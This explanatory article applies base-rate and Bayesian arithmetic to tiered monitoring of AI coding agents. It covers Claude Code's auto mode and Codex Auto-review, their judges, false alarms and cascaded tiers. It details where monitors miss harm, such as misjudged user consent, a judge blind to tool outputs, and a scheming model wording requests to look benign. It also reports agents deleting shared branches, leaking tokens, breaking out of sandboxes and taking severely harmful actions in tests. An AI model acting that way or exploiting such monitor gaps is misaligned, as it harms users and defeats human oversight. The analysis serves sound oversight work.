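# Base rates, false alarms and selection effects in tiered monitoring of AI agents

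## How tiered monitoring of an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running shell commands, editing files and calling websites. Each tool call it proposes counts as one action, and a long session contains more actions than a person could check carefully. Tiered monitoring automates most of this checking. A first tier (a sandbox, a set of rules or a lightweight classifier) lets most actions run immediately and escalates the rest, meaning it sends them for closer review. A second AI model, the judge, approves or denies most of the escalated actions, and a person reviews the few it leaves undecided.

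Tiered monitoring came into wide use in 2026 through two coding agents. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on March 24, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex, whose design Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Until then, users who wanted an agent to act outside a closed environment mostly had to either approve risky actions one at a time or switch the checks off. Approving actions one at a time tends to become a habit, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts.

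### One action, from proposal to verdict

A developer might ask Codex to investigate a slow database and save a report to the company's internal drive. The agent writes the report to a file in the project folder. Nothing reviews that action because it stays inside the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files, networks and programs the agent can reach. By default, the agent can write only in the current workspace and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A few folders within the workspace are also read-only, including the one that holds the project's version history.

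Saving to the internal drive requires network access, so the agent must ask permission to leave the sandbox. With Auto-review on, that request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the developer. This second agent is the judge (OpenAI's term is "reviewer", Anthropic's is "classifier"). It approves the request because the developer asked for the upload. Then the upload fails, and the agent proposes to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic lists this same fallback among the actions that auto mode has stopped inside the company.

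For the second request, the judge receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation. The transcript omits the agent's hidden reasoning. The judge can run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it seldom does. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them. A high-risk action can go ahead only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids it. The judge denies critical actions regardless of what the user wanted. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run.

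The judge is a separate model because the main agent is trained to complete the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that this training pushes it to get around an approval step as it would any other obstacle. The judge makes only one decision, which the developers can test and improve separately.

If the agent tries to publish a company report on a public site, the judge should issue a denial, which stops the action from running. Denials are this system's alarms, like those of a smoke detector or an intrusion detection program. The agent receives the judge's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It may continue by a safer route; otherwise it must stop and ask. Here it could try the internal drive again later or ask the developer where the report may go. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way forward by itself after more than half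 of its denials.

Codex stops the current turn (the work that follows a user's message) after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The developer can also overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The judge still reviews the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let the user authorize the action.

A security team may become involved later still. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex on its staff's machines. After security software raises an alert about something Codex did, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions, then passes an analysis to the company's security staff. This can help them contain or understand an incident, but the action has usually run by then.

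### Auto mode: rules, a fast filter, then reasoning

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that starts with rules rather than a sandbox. A fixed allowlist passes tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and users can add narrow rules of their own. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without classifier review, because users can inspect and undo them with version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project.

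The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter reads the case and outputs a single token, yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason before answering, and the second answer decides whether the action runs. The reasoning stage removes most of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the filter flagged. Using reasoning only on flagged cases saves money.

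Auto mode also differs from Codex in what the judge reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and all tool outputs, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls. The judge therefore never sees the agent's justifications for a bad action, and hostile text in a web page never reaches it directly. But the judge also lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent got the job's number from a real query or made it up. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the judge performed worse on a test set of overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A separate probe scans tool outputs before they reach the main agent and adds a warning when one looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

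After a denial, Claude Code tells the agent why and lets it continue. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to prompting the user as usual. In the original design, an unattended run ended when it reached this limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent in an unattended run keeps working while the denied action stays blocked.

The classifier was Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Sonnet 5 by default, although Anthropic's servers increasingly do the review themselves as part of the session. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", because the rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

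The two companies differ on who gets an AI judge by default. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and in current versions interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in it on every plan. In Codex, the developer remains the default reviewer. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommends asking the user for most tasks, and users must enable Auto-review in the desktop app's settings before they can use it there. The judge behind Auto-review has probably also changed since April. Trębacz and colleagues reported using GPT-5.4, which was due to be removed from Codex on August 31 for users who sign in with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026).

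### Permission needed or suspicion raised

Much of the statistics of tiered monitoring depends on what triggers an escalation. A sandbox escalates actions based on the permissions they need, while a classifier escalates actions that look suspicious.

A command that fetches Google's home page poses almost no risk, but it must go to review under Codex's default settings because it uses the network. In auto mode, the fast filter would most likely let it run without passing it to the reasoning stage. A command that deletes the only copy of a folder of old data inside the workspace needs no extra permission in Codex and can run unreviewed. Auto mode sends shell commands to the classifier, and the default block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

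Neither principle is safer in every case. The operating system enforces a sandbox boundary consistently, and clever wording cannot change it, but the boundary does not track harm. Suspicion tracks harm only as well as the model's judgment allows. Auto mode does not rely on suspicion alone, since its allowlist and its automatic approval of project edits sort actions by type first. Users can also run Claude Code's own sandbox together with auto mode. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent CoCo, in which a language model reviews the actions that earlier steps leave undecided. If that model fails to answer, CoCo shows the user the ordinary approval prompt.

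### What the judge is looking for

Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons why an agent might take a harmful action. The one they know best from their own incident log is overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to reach it but does more than the user would approve. One agent, asked to tidy up old branches of a code repository, deleted branches on the shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. For example, it might take a shared database for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own.

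The other two reasons involve a goal that is not the user's. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic described the design of auto mode, it wrote that it did not then see this kind of misalignment in practice, and it tuned the classifier to overeagerness and mistakes, of which it had real examples. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that the company's Auto-review should not count as protection against a scheming model, which could word its request to look benign or do its damage inside the sandbox.

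In the first two cases especially, the text of a command does not show whether it is harmful. A force push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository, is routine if the user asked for it on that branch and destructive otherwise. According to Claude Code's documentation, "you can force-push" does not authorize any force push, because the user has to name the branch. Anyone counting harmful actions must therefore first decide what the user authorized, and two careful people may well disagree about that.

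### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of Auto-review's use inside OpenAI. They call it illustrative because the proportions depend on the use and on how the sandbox is set up. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The judge reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted somebody.

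These counts are impressive as a measure of convenience, but they don't measure safety because they don't show how many of the 10,000 actions were harmful. All 7 denials may have stopped something bad, or all 7 may have been mistakes while 30 harmful actions were among the 713 approvals. The published totals would be the same in either case. The 4 safer paths don't settle the question, because an agent can also find another route after the judge refuses something harmless. Anthropic overlooks this problem when it reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. A classifier that denied harmless actions at random could produce the same figure.

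Judging how well the monitoring works requires splitting each total into harmful and harmless cases. The table does this with invented numbers that fit OpenAI's totals.

| What happened to the action | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox, unreviewed | 1 | 9,279 | 9,280 |
| Judge approved it | 1 | 712 | 713 |
| Judge denied it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 9,996 | 10,000 |

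Every action now has one of four outcomes. The system caught 2 harmful actions and missed 2, one of which the judge never saw. It raised 5 false alarms, and it correctly passed the remaining 9,991 actions. Five rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any test: 4 in 10,000, or 0.04%.
- Recall is the share of harmful actions that the system catches: 2 of 4, or 50%.
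- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that get through, here the other 50%. Recall and miss rate always add up to 100%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that end in a denial: 5 of 9,996, or 0.05%.
- Precision is the share of denials that concern harmful actions: 2 of 7, or 29%.

The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the 5 false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the system denies, which is tiny here. Precision is the share of denials that are real catches, and it is under half here because the false alarms outnumber the catches.

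The rates above describe the whole system. On the 720 actions it reviewed, the judge caught 2 of the 3 harmful ones, a recall of 67%, and wrongly denied 5 of the 717 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 0.7%, which is fourteen times the system's rate. Precision is 2 in 7 for both the judge and the system, because every denial comes from the judge.

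## Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

In the invented example, most denials were false alarms even though the monitoring rarely denied a harmless action, because harmless actions outnumbered harmful ones by about 2,500 to 1. The same effect occurs when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, and Bayes' theorem describes it exactly.

### Bayes' theorem for alarms

H stands for "the action is harmful" and A for "the action sets off an alarm", so P(H) is the base rate. A vertical bar means "given that". Recall is P(A | H), the probability of an alarm given harm, and the false alarm rate is P(A | not H). Precision is P(H | A), the probability of harm given an alarm. The expressions for recall and precision contain the same two letters in opposite order, and people easily confuse them. For example, someone told that a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions may wrongly infer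 that 99% of its alarms are correct.

There are two ways to work out the probability that an action is harmful and also sets off an alarm, one starting from the harmful actions and one from the alarms:

P(H) × P(A | H) = P(A) × P(H | A)

Dividing both sides by P(A) leaves precision alone on the right. P(A) itself has two parts, because every alarm comes from either a harmful action or a harmless one. Substituting those parts gives Bayes' theorem in the form that monitoring needs:

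precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

In the invented example, real catches make up 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0002 of all actions, and false alarms make up 0.9996 × 0.0005, or about 0.0005. Precision is 0.0002 ÷ 0.0007, the same 29% as before.

The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds of harm are the probability that an action is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless, so 4 harmful actions among 10,000 give odds of 4 to 9,996. The formula for P(not H | A) has the same denominator as the formula for precision. Dividing one by the other removes it:

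odds of harm after an alarm = odds of harm before × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 50% ÷ 0.05%, or about 1,000, and it turns odds of 4 to 9,996 into odds of 2 to 5. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so 0.4 ÷ 1.4 gives 29% again.

The odds form of Bayes' rule separates the monitor's quality from the agent's behavior. It also shows that alarms are right more often than wrong exactly when the likelihood ratio is larger than the odds against harm. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio must exceed 9,999. Even a monitor with perfect recall would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 or lower to reach that.

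### Axelsson's million log records

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He published a fuller version in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 99 sick people and 9,999 healthy people test positive, so someone with a positive result has about a 1% chance of being ill.

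He then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produced about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each a log entry about something a user or program did. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs, that each would affect ten records. The base rate was therefore 20 intrusive records in a million, or 2 in 100,000. He treated every ten records as one event, so a day had 100,000 events, including two intrusions.

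Suppose the detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 100,000. The security officer gets two real alarms and about one false alarm a day, so precision is 66%. With a recall of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, precision is 58%. If the detector wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones, and precision falls to about 2%, even though the detector still handles 99.9% of harmless events correctly. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by that point.

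Real intrusion detectors have performed about as badly as the one in Axelsson's example, where 98% of alarms are false even though the detector flags only 0.1% of harmless events. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports that more than 90% of the alarms from typical systems are false, and that the figure is as high as 99% for many systems. The paper calls this share of alarms the "false alarm rate", which is common but confusing because the term can also mean the share of harmless events that are flagged.

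Cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowered the detector's precision by only eight percentage points. Axelsson explained this by the weights in the formula, which multiplies recall by 0.00002 and the false alarm rate by 0.99998. The odds form suggests a slightly different explanation. Doubling recall improves the odds that an alarm is real as much as halving the false alarm rate does, but recall cannot rise above 100%. A detector that catches 70% of intrusions can improve those odds by a factor of at most 1.43 by raising recall, while its false alarm rate might still fall by a factor of ten or a thousand. Recall matters much more for the harm that gets through, since raising it from 70% to 100% would eliminate missed intrusions.

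The absence of an alarm, by contrast, always looks reassuring. In Axelsson's installation, an event that raises no alarm has at least a 99.998% probability of being harmless, and the detector's recall barely changes that figure. It would still be 99.998% with the detector unplugged, because that is the share of all events that are harmless. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

It is fairer to judge the absence of an alarm by how much it lowers the odds of harm. Silence multiplies those odds by the miss rate divided by the share of harmless events that raise no alarm. For a detector with 70% recall and few false alarms, this factor is about 0.3, so silence lowers the odds by roughly 70%. For a detector that is switched off, the factor is 1, so silence leaves the odds unchanged.

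### An agent gate at four base rates

The same calculation works for a gate that approves or denies an agent's actions. Suppose it catches 83% of harmful actions and denies 0.4% of harmless ones, as Anthropic's tests of auto mode suggested. Its likelihood ratio is about 208. The table shows the expected results for a million judged actions at four base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
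|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The gate is equally good in all four rows. It denies about 4,000 harmless actions in each, because nearly all actions are harmless at all four base rates. The number of harmful actions it denies changes with the base rate. Half the denials are correct when about 1 action in 209 is harmful, and below that base rate most are wrong.

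At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.04% would increase precision to 17%, but five out of six denials would still be wrong.

In every row, an approval lowers the odds of harm to about a sixth of what they were. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, about 1 approved action in 5,900 is harmful. Saying that "99.98% of approved actions are harmless" makes this improvement sound much larger than it is, because 99.9% of actions were harmless before screening.

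A gate with 2% precision can still be useful. It stops 83 of every 100 harmful actions, and whether that is worth 4,000 mistaken denials depends on how much trouble a denial causes. But a user who sees a denial has little reason to think the agent was doing anything wrong.

### One benchmark result, recalculated

Benchmarks can hide this effect because their designers fill them with harmful cases to measure detection better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defects. A natural sample of 100 would contain only 2 defects, so one miss would move the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 routine items, 40 borderline ones and 40 defects measures detection much better, but the evaluator then has to reweight the results to match the real mix.

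Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, did this reweighting for monitors of coding agents. They used language models to generate whole runs based on 127 patterns drawn from security incidents, attack catalogs and agent behavior they had seen at work. In a rogue run, the agent steps outside its authorized task in a harmful way. Each rogue run is paired with a clean run in which the agent does the same task faithfully. Annotators marked the step at which each rogue run goes wrong. The final test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, built from incident patterns not used to develop the monitors.

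The best monitor was a judge that used GPT-4.1-mini to assess each step in context. It flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, a likelihood ratio of 17. In the test set, where half the runs were rogue, its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was about 94%. Felicia and colleagues recalculated precision for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger test collection of 7,935 runs, and got 60%. If 0.1% of runs were rogue, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1.7%.

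Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% realistic and even conservative, because agents failed far more often in other published tests: 23.9% of the time in ToolEmu and at least 62.5% in AgentHarm. But those tests used risky or openly harmful tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary work goes wrong. Felicia and colleagues also note that real rogue events are too rare for statistics. Even their 60% is therefore a projection for an unusually dangerous mix of work.

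The projection also assumes that the judge errs as often on ordinary harmless runs as it did on clean twins of rogue runs, and the twins may be harder to judge than average. The false alarm rate of 5.6% comes from a small test, in which the judge flagged 6 of 108 clean runs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 12%. Across that interval, precision could range from 42% to 77% at the higher base rate and from 0.8% to 3.6% at the lower one. These two ranges are far apart, so uncertainty about the base rate matters more than the small sample does.

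The weaker monitors show why recall alone is a poor guide. A set of 847 text patterns flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs, but it also flagged 77.8% of the clean ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1.1, so an alarm raised the chance that a run was rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%. Felicia and colleagues also tried a tiered design in which the patterns cleared or flagged the steps they matched with confidence and passed only the uncertain ones to the judge. It caught 75.9% of rogue runs and flagged 44.4% of clean ones. The judge alone caught more rogue runs and flagged fewer clean ones, because in the tiered design the judge never reviewed the patterns' confident mistakes.

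### Actions, runs and sessions

StepShield's percentages are for whole runs, while the gate in the table judges single actions. Even a low false alarm rate per action adds up over a long session. If the gate wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the probability that 100 harmless actions all pass is 0.996^100, or 67%. A session with 100 such actions therefore has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

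Errors within a session are probably not independent, because an agent may propose the same unusual command ten times, and a judge that misreads it once will tend to misread it again. False alarms would then be concentrated in fewer sessions. In the extreme case, where the judge treats all the actions in a session alike, only 0.4% of sessions would have a false alarm, but each would have 100 of them. The rate per action would be the same as with independent errors, but the gate's users would experience it very differently.

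The base rate also depends on the unit. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and no session has more than one harmful action, then 1 session in 100 contains harm. Out of 1,000 sessions, the gate would catch about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and raise false alarms in about 327 of the harmless sessions. Precision is about 2.5% per session, slightly higher than the 2% per action only because several false alarms in one session count once.

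Combining a per-session base rate with a per-action false alarm rate is a serious mistake. If 1% of sessions contain harm and the gate's false alarm rate is 0.4% per action, putting both figures into Bayes' theorem gives a precision of 68%, which is about 30 times too high.

Counting whole runs can also make a false alarm look like a success, because the usual scoring counts an alert in a rogue run as a catch even if it comes five steps early and flags a harmless command. More than three-quarters of the alerts from StepShield's text patterns came on harmless steps before any violation, as did 7% of the GPT-4.1-mini judge's detections. For a gate that approves or denies single actions, each of these early alerts is a false alarm.

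### How often agents do harm

AI agents have no single base rate. It depends on the model, on the task, and on what the environment lets the agent reach.

Different versions of one model line can behave very differently. Anthropic ran tests in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened and recorded how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). These scenarios were built to give the model an opening, so the figures are not rates of harm in normal use. A similar gap in normal use would, however, change a gate's precision. If a gate had a precision of 17% with one model, and its users switched to a model that did harm a thirteenth as often, the users would be safer, but precision would fall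 to under 2% with no change in the gate.

The base rate can depend even more on the environment. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company thought Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. In August the company found a fourth incident, a single run, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including training environments and evaluations unrelated to security. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, for a total of seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The incidents are almost the same in both counts, but the base rates differ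 by a factor of about 3,000 because the second count includes far more transcripts.

Both figures are minimums, because they leave out anything the searches overlooked. In the larger, tiered search, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts came from the severe incidents.

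Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, with a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates apply only once a model is already in a very bad situation. Estimating a base rate for deployment also requires knowing how often such situations arise.

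Rates from monitored use are far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one response from the model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's document on the earlier Mythos Preview, gives a similar upper limit for monitored use, but rates of 0.8% to 48% in tests of destructive actions, depending on the model and the setting. The share of actions that are harmful may differ from the rates in monitored use, because a completion can contain several actions or none and a monitor counts only what it detects. If that share is near 1 in 10,000, the hypothetical gate's precision is about 2%, and it is lower still if harm is rarer.

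A company might hope to work out the base rate from its own denials. The share of actions that a judge denies is the sum of its catches and its false alarms, and rearranging that sum gives:

base rate = (share denied − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

OpenAI's judge denied 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed, or 0.97%. If its recall were 83% and its false alarm rate 0.4%, about 5 of the 720 would have been harmful. If its false alarm rate were 0.97%, none would have been. When harm is rare, most denials are the judge's mistakes, so estimating the number of harmful actions from denials requires far more than seven denials and a false alarm rate accurate to a small fraction of a percentage point.

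### How well Axelsson's assumptions hold up

The obvious objection to Axelsson's argument is that he made up the base rate. He acknowledged this, calling his probabilities subjective and asking for measurements to replace them. He also overstated the problem when he suggested that it would persist until intrusions reached something like 30% of activity. By his own formula, ten times as many intrusions, still only 2 events in 10,000, would raise the precision of his best detector from 66% to 95%. But for most alarms to be right, the false alarm rate still has to be smaller than the base rate multiplied by recall, or very nearly so, and this condition doesn't depend on the base rate he assumed.

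Axelsson left open whether good enough detectors are possible. In 1999 he doubted that any method could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching even half of the intrusions. By 2000 he had compared this target with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, but the best ones came close to the target. He suspected that one of the tests, run for the US defense research agency DARPA, made detectors look better than they were, because the attacks varied between training and testing while the harmless traffic did not. A detector could then score well just by being closely fitted to that traffic. He concluded that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they could.

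His choice of unit is more open to criticism. He treated every intrusion as ten records, which he wrote "somewhat skirted the issue" of how much data a detector needs to recognize an attack. An impostor using a stolen password may leave traces in thousands of records. A detector that considers them together has much more evidence than one that judges ten at a time, so its likelihood ratio can be higher. Similarly, when an agent copies private data out in several small steps, each step may look ordinary even though the sequence looks suspicious. A larger unit helps when it gives the monitor more evidence about each case, but merely adding up the same separate verdicts by session, as in the calculation above, changes very little.

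Axelsson also treated all intrusions as one kind of event, although some are much easier to detect than others. For agents, a single recall figure can likewise obscure a large difference between, say, overeager deletions and prompt injection attacks. An alarm is also less likely to indicate a particular kind of harm than harm in general. If only 2% of alarms were correct, a tenth of harmful actions came from prompt injection, and the gate caught every kind of harm equally well, then only 0.2% of alarms would be for prompt injections.

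Security teams also have to decide how to respond to alarms. Axelsson imagined one busy security officer who investigates or ignores each alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem but models individual users, each either a hacker or a normal user, who may set off many signals over time. Acting on every signal is too costly when hackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper works out how long a security team should wait after a signal before acting. Because the optimal rule is hard to apply in many situations, the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than common alternatives such as m-strike policies, under which the team acts after a set number of signals.

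The odds form shows why waiting for a second alarm can help. If two alarms about the same user or agent were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. For the gate with a ratio of 208, two alarms would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 81%. Two verdicts from the same judge about similar actions are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller, possibly much smaller. Waiting also helps only when the source of harm persists, such as a hacker or an agent hijacked by a hidden instruction. If an agent wipes a database by mistake in an otherwise innocent session, there may be no second alarm.

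Codex and Claude Code partly avoid this difficulty. They block each denied action immediately, however likely the denial is to be a mistake, but take the more disruptive step of interrupting the agent's work only after several denials. The limit of three denials in a row is an m-strike policy, except that each strike also blocks an action.

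## How the errors of two tiers combine

Auto mode's gate, which catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly denies 0.4% of harmless ones, consists of two detectors in sequence, a fast filter and a reasoning stage. The filter alone wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The combined rate is lower because Claude Code denies an action only if both detectors flag it, and the errors of such a pair follow an exact rule.

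### When both tiers must flag

Let F₁ mean "the first tier flags the action" and F₂ "the second tier flags it". The probability that a harmful action sets off both is:

P(F₁ and F₂ | H) = P(F₁ | H) × P(F₂ | F₁ and H)

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it assumes nothing about how the tiers work or whether they make similar mistakes. The same equation holds for harmless actions. In words:

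system recall = first tier's recall × second tier's recall on the harmful actions it receives

system false alarm rate = first tier's false alarm rate × second tier's false alarm rate on the harmless actions it receives

Dividing one line by the other shows that the likelihood ratios multiply too, as long as the second tier's ratio is also calculated from the actions that tier receives.

No factor can exceed 1, so adding a second tier can lower the false alarm rate and recall but cannot raise either. The second tier can remove false alarms from the first, but even a perfect judge there cannot catch a harmful action that the first tier let through.

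*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) uses this rule to find faces in photographs, where very few patches of the image contain a face. Its example has ten stages, each of which keeps 99% of the faces it receives and 30% of everything else. Recall is then 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the false alarm rate is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. A detector that wrongly keeps 30% of non-faces would be useless alone, but ten in a row work well if each almost never misses a face.

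Leaving out "it receives" can put the answer far off, as a bowel cancer example in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows. The data cover 1,309 patients who took the same stool test twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, the first test was positive for 9.9% and the second for 8.5%. Multiplying those figures predicts that both tests would be positive for about 0.8% of them. The real figure was 4.8%, because the second test was positive for 63 of the 129 whom the first had flagged. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second one's error rates depend on the first one's result. Two tiers that monitor the same agent will usually tend to agree.

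Doctors call the rule that requires both tests to flag a case "believe the negative". Under the opposite rule, "believe the positive", either test can raise the alarm. This rule can catch cases the first test missed, but only because the people it cleared also take the second test. In the bowel cancer data, the rule would have found no extra cancers and added 48 false alarms, but the sample included only 10 cancers, so this is weak evidence about the rule's value in general.

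### Anthropic's two stages

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026. The first set, 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, gave the false alarm rate. The second was a small sample of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which employees had denied at the time or someone had flagged later. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised. The last row of the table is the ratio of the other two.

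| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data theft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Reasoning stage, on what it receives | 4.7% | 11% | 4.0% |

The filter catches 93.4% of overeager actions and the pair catches 83%, so the reasoning stage must catch 83 ÷ 93.4, or about 89%, of the overeager actions that reach it. The filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and the pair denies 0.4%, so the reasoning stage denies 0.4 ÷ 8.5, or about 4.7%, of the harmless actions that reach it. The filter's likelihood ratio is 93.4 ÷ 8.5, or about 11. The reasoning stage multiplies that by about 19, which gives the 208 used earlier for the whole gate.

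In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 of a million judged actions was harmful, and the gate's precision was 17%. The filter flags 934 of the 1,000 harmful actions and about 84,900 harmless ones. Harmful actions therefore make up about 1.1% of those that reach the reasoning stage, about 11 times the original 0.1%.

Of the 170 harmful actions that run, the filter missed 66 and the reasoning stage released 104. The reasoning stage therefore accounts for more of the misses, although it examines actions more thoroughly, and the same is true of the artificial data theft. A perfect filter would cut the overall miss rate only from 17% to about 11%, if the reasoning stage still caught 89% of the harmful actions it received. A reasoning stage that never released a harmful action would cut it to 6.6%.

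Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force push. In others, it treated an earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Reasoning may allow the model to rationalize approving an action, which it can't do in a one-word answer, but the published results don't test this.

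*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper about automated security testing, gives an example in which a lightweight scorer catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones. A judge then checks the flagged attacks, catching 85% of the successful ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the failed ones. If 5% of attacks succeed and the two make independent errors, adding the judge raises precision from 14% to 57%. The paper warns that two prompts to the same model don't form a cascade and are only "one detector with extra latency", because both will fail on the same inputs.

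Auto mode is close to the arrangement the paper dismisses, since its two stages use the same model and input. Yet the second stage's likelihood ratio on flagged actions was about 19, whereas it would have been 1 if the second reading had merely repeated the first. Asking a model to reason evidently changes its verdicts enough to be useful. A different model in the second stage might have done better, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

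### Why the filter flags too much

A false alarm from the filter only adds one more call to the model and a short delay. If the filter's decisions were final, its 8.5% false alarm rate would be terrible, because a session with 100 harmless actions would typically have eight or nine wrongful denials. A miss by the filter lets the harmful action run. Since a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to lower the filter's threshold until it misses very little, which is why the filter is instructed to lean toward blocking.

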